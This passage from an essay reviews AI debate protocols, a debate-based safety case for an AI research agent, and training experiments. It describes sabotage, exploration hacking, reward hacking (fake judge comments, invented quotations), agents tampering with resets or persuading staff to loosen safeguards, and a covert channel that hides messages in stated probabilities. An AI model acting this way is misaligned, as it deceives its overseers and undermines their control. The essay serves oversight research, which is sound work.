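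Barnes's objection concerns completeness. One could always have stopped obfuscated lies by distrusting every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard problem, which she posed in 2020, was to do this without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. The new protocol rejects many of them, including any argument in which errors can accumulate, and Barnes said that it doesn't solve the examples in the original post. The corrected definition allows such arguments in principle, but only with as much work as checking everything, so her objection still holds.

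Barnes thought debate might still work if obfuscated arguments were rare in practice, either because they are hard to build or because most things a model knows have a compact and stable justification. She thought counterexamples to the second reason were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations. Debate might also work if somebody designed a protocol that recognised when the debaters understood an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even within a long and fragile proof, and a better protocol would give debaters credit for this ability.

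Irving agreed with her. He wanted more debate experiments with people and more datasets designed to provoke obfuscation, and said that the follow-up experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes suggested using well-trained judges and testing whether they reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau, then at AISI, disagreed slightly. He thought the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, unless they already saw the problem as one of completeness only.

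Another commenter asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have the same abilities, as copies of one model would, and that any result of this kind requires Bob to know what Alice knows. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold if Alice is the stronger model.

I think Barnes has the stronger argument on the practical question, because the theorem shows what happens to stable honest arguments but gives no evidence about how many important arguments are stable.

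### Letting Bob reject fragile arguments

In 2026 Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and now has to say which are true. If Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive, with ρ above an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there. At the end, a person checks the one remaining claim.

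Bob only needs to know how the subclaims combine, not which ones are false. Stability is equivalent to *fractional block sensitivity*, an existing measure of how easily scattered errors can flip a function's output. Bob can compute it by linear programming, a standard optimisation method, and the same calculation gives how often he should pick each subclaim. If he picks at those rates and Alice's claim is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim. For example, if she says that two thirds of the studies support her, he picks one of those studies at random. If most studies don't in fact support her, she must have misreported at least a quarter of the ones he picks from, so his chance of picking a misreported study is at least 1 in 4.

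He needs similar luck in every round, so one debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows the result for five rounds in which each claim rests on 99 subclaims.

| Argument in each round | ρ | Guaranteed chance that one debate catches a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of 99 studies agree | 4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 50 of 99 studies agree | 50 | 1 in about 310 million |
| All 99 steps must be right | 99 | 1 in about 9.5 billion |

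In the first case, about 4,700 debates would catch a lie with 99% probability. That is a lot of human checks for one question, but far fewer than the 9.5 billion end points in the full tree. Chen and colleagues' condition on single-prover audits is a special case of low sensitivity, because a computation that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers has a ρ of at most about 1/ε.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy for both debaters. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins every time, and Bob's best method no longer depends on Alice's strategy. The guarantee also holds for every question, whereas the 2025 theorem requires Alice to be right only on average and allows her to be wrong on a small share of questions. Li and colleagues expect training to be much more stable and tractable with this kind of equilibrium. Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim she might have to defend.

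They also proved that the number of queries can't be much lower. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ in each of d rounds, any checker that treats human judgement as a black box needs a number of queries proportional to ρ^d. This holds even if the checker can see the entire argument tree and has help from an honest Bob. With fewer queries, there is always some set of errors that would change the final answer and that the checker would probably miss.

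The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker that can learn whether a subclaim is true only by querying human judgement. But a Bob who can solve the same problems as Alice may know more than those queries reveal, and Li and colleagues suggest that a future protocol might use his knowledge to overcome the limit. Such a protocol would be close to Barnes's second hope, but nobody has found one yet.

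## The safety case built on debate, and the evidence for its claims

A debate protocol only sets the rules of a game. Before a company could rely on a model trained with one, somebody would have to show that the model had learned to play well, that playing well meant giving correct answers, and that its answers would stay correct after deployment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines such an argument for a hypothetical AI research agent.

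The agent is somewhat better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. Developers send questions to an offline datacentre, where the agent can run whatever experiments it needs for about 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger is sabotage, since the agent could fake its data or slip false claims and faulty code into the paper. The sketch makes four claims:

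1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Honesty here means giving correct answers, so an innocent mistake counts against the agent as much as a lie. The developers therefore don't have to work out what the agent intends.

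### Claim 1: training reaches the equilibrium

When a model's reward stops rising, developers can tell that training has settled, but the safety case requires it to have settled where neither debater could do much better with any other policy. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that training can find such a point. A computer can quickly solve leader-and-follower games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is far too large for that.

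They guess that the main obstacle is *exploration hacking*. If a model with aims of its own never tries a certain kind of counterargument, training can't reinforce that kind of argument, and the reward levels off much as it would at the equilibrium. The sketch therefore requires an *exploration guarantee*, evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward.

Nobody knows how to get one. One suggestion is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Another is to draw many answers from a trusted model and use the best to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will also need new ways to look inside the model. They would rather try to detect missed reward than scheming itself, because missed reward is easier to define.

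A reader of UK AISI's forum version of the sketch thought this moved most of the difficulty into the guarantee. In the worst case, developers would need to make the model reveal anything it knows that people can verify, even a secret password it would never produce by chance. The reader considered that almost as hard as alignment. The reader also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so nobody could tell when they were good enough.

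Training might fail even if no model holds anything back. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives an artificial example in which the debaters have to learn what the judge will accept. Two opposed debaters, each following a strategy that is optimal by its own measure, can get half of all questions wrong no matter how long they train, while two cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

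Guan and Hou made the first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate, presented at an AAAI symposium in 2026. They used multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob began as copies of Llama 3.2, a small open model with one billion parameters. They debated whether a given answer was right, and larger commercial models judged in place of a human.

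Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Bob learned in every round from the gap between his probabilities and the judge's verdicts. Alice learned in every fifth round, from rewards for exposing Bob's errors and for reaching correct answers. Neither clearly improved. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, Alice's average reward was mostly below zero, and her behaviour barely differed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob's estimates were all near 50%.

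Guan and Hou call this a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. A game can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving models a signal that leads them there. Alice's incoherent subclaims made the judge's verdicts noisier. The noise made it harder for Bob to learn, which weakened the signal for Alice. Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and not a matter of scale, but the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and no direct test for obfuscation. Alice also had at most 20 updates in the main run. The study shows that the protocol is hard to train, but it is weak evidence about what well-trained debaters would do, and Guan and Hou say that it doesn't refute the theory.

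### Claim 2: the equilibrium is mostly honest

Developers can't check the agent's hardest answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with the full tree of arguments and counterarguments, in which a person, or a model imitating one, judges every end point. Nobody could run this tree in practice, but if debate gives nearly the same answers as the tree would, and the tree's answers are mostly true, then debate's answers are mostly true as well. Obfuscated arguments could make debate and the tree disagree, and small errors in an unstable argument could change the result.

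The full tree could also be wrong. Suppose Alice argues that a model is robust because it withstood 200 known attacks, and that a robust model needs no monitoring. The first claim is true if "robust" means resistant to those 200 attacks, and the second is true if it means resistant to every attack. A person who sees only one branch would accept the claim in it. Cross-examination could expose the trick, because Bob could ask a separate copy of Alice what "robust" means, but prover-estimator debate has no such step. Some true answers may have no tree at all. For example, a researcher may sense that an experiment is promising based on years of examples.

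The judgements at the end points are another weakness. Random human errors should average out during training, but errors that most people share won't. In standard online learning, a learner's error rate can fall to the rate of wrong labels, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* shows that in debate, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge.

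Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, lists a separate post by Irving on this problem, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. A reply under UK AISI's forum post describes the idea, which is to assume that people are right most of the time on a natural range of questions, and to look for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate leads too far outside that range. The reply compares this with Newtonian physics. Someone unaware of relativity can still know the speeds at which physicists have tested Newton's laws, and decline to answer questions about higher speeds.

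The reader who had raised the issue doubted that people could define the limits of their philosophical ideas so clearly. The reply accepted that the approach caps what people can get from AI, because the debaters may know the better theory but be unable to convince anyone of it. Buhl and colleagues also suggest letting debaters block questions they expect people to be biased about. They chose to focus on AI research partly because they expect moral and emotional biases to matter less there.

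### What debate training has achieved so far

The strongest evidence that debate training can reward correct answers comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to play two roles, Alice and Bob, on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob wrote a critique, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The judge stayed the same throughout training, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

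They compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the same judge assesses Alice's solution without hearing from Bob. Under RLAIF, the model learned to fool the judge, a form of *reward hacking*, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, Alice was adding fake comments from the judge or Bob about 90% of the time. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

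When Bob took part, the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer, and accuracy held up after its peak. The peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6% for RLAIF. A model rewarded with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and that model. Kenton and colleagues think the lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because without the correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

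They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Debate still helped, and giving Alice a chance to reply to Bob helped more. In another test they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction. They call this a relatively mild test and leave testing misbehaviour learned in training to future work.

Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. He still learned to quibble over the wording of problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from Alice. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers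 restrict them. They report that in a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) also saw accuracy rise while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

The DeepMind result supports claim 2 in a limited way. A trained opponent can keep a weak judge useful and make Alice's answers more accurate, even when the opponent argues dishonestly. But the experiment used a single critique, sometimes with a reply, rather than the theory's recursive debate. The result also bears on claim 1, because matches between versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training suggested that both may have stopped improving about 40% of the way through. Nobody knows whether they had reached the equilibrium for that judge or had got stuck before reaching it.

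Two other studies tested debate only as a judging aid. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate improved a weaker model's verdicts on code and logic problems in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most weaker AI judges made no comparable gain. This difference matters for a safety case that relies on models to imitate human judges.

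### Claims 3 and 4: errors stay rare and do little harm

A model that answers correctly in training might behave differently afterwards, either because the questions change or because it was only pretending. In the sketch, the developers deal with this by continuing to train the agent while it works. Every action goes through debate, and they retrain the model after every k actions. They also train a copy of the model to check the finished paper, run several debates about it, and use the paper only if it passes every one.

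This requires a *low-stakes setting*, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. If h is the most harm one decision can do, h × k must be small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect reward signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than h × k × √T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the agent still errs at a rate ε′ because the signal is imperfect, the bound gains a second term, h × ε′ × T, and the bound on the average loss never falls below about h × ε′.

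Buhl and colleagues treat each of these errors as if the agent had chosen it to do as much damage as possible. Claim 4 then depends on whether the agent can make enough of them in one run.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 10 bad actions. The agent makes one error per run on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 10 or more in a run is about 1 in 10 million. But an agent that makes no errors in nine runs and 10 in the tenth has the same average rate, and it sabotages one run in ten. At two runs a day, that is one sabotaged run every five days. If errors can cluster, the average rate guarantees only that the chance of sabotage in a run is at most 1 in 10.

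The sketch proposes resetting the agent and the datacentre between runs to prevent clustering, so that errors can't add up from one run to the next. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that copies of one model might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike. Resets also don't prevent several errors within a single run, like the 10 in the illustration. Protection against those has to come from retraining and from the check on the finished paper, which both rely on debate to detect the errors.

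In the comments under UK AISI's post, one of the authors agreed that claim 4 was the weakest part. They said the sketch should have put more emphasis on the possibility that the safeguards won't stay in place, for example because the agent persuades staff to relax them or tampers with its own training. They were more hopeful that other controls could handle this for a time, while debate caught subtler sabotage.

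### Objections to the argument as a whole

A model can give correct answers and still act in misaligned ways. It could write a paper that misleads through emphasis without stating anything false, or make many choices that look harmless but add up to harm. Buhl and colleagues list getting from honesty to alignment as an open problem. They hope that debating each action as well as the final paper will help. AISI has also been working on "unexploitable search", which aims to stop a model from misusing choices that its task leaves open.

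*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes a related weakness in the 2023 protocol for noisy human judgement, which lets Alice misstate her probabilities slightly without losing. If the true figure is 75%, for example, she could state 75.1% or 74.9% to send one of two hidden messages. Each number reveals very little, but the total leaked can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the verdict stays correct. The paper proposes checking for a persistent bias across several rounds, which limits the leak but doesn't rule it out. An agent that can reach outside its datacentre only through its answers could find such a channel useful.

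Safety engineers object to the form of the argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) include the debate sketch in their survey of AI safety cases, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, they write, work on a safety case starts during design and continues until decommissioning. Engineers identify hazards, remove or reduce them, and record the remaining risk. But AI safety cases mostly defend a finished system at deployment. If AI developers leave out these established practices, the use of safety cases in other industries is no reason to trust theirs.

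The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than a case built only on final tests, because much of its argument concerns how developers train the model, and training continues after deployment. But the sketch starts from a pre-trained model. It also covers only one of its three threats in detail, false research, and not malicious code or the agent's escape.

Buhl and colleagues write that their argument is "not strong with current techniques", call the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap, and expect good human judgements to be among the hardest parts to get. They still think the argument could be useful, because early advanced systems under careful restrictions might do the alignment research needed for more dangerous successors.

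Claims 3 and 4 fail in high-stakes settings, where a single mistake could be disastrous and retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest generating many possible actions and applying debate to them before the agent carries any out. To detect exploration hacking, they want a method for finding the conditions in which a model misbehaves, and they think the same method could supply training data that resembles real use. They also hope that people make fewer errors about severe harms than about minor ones, so that whatever debate misses is mostly unimportant. They are "far from confident" that any of this will work.
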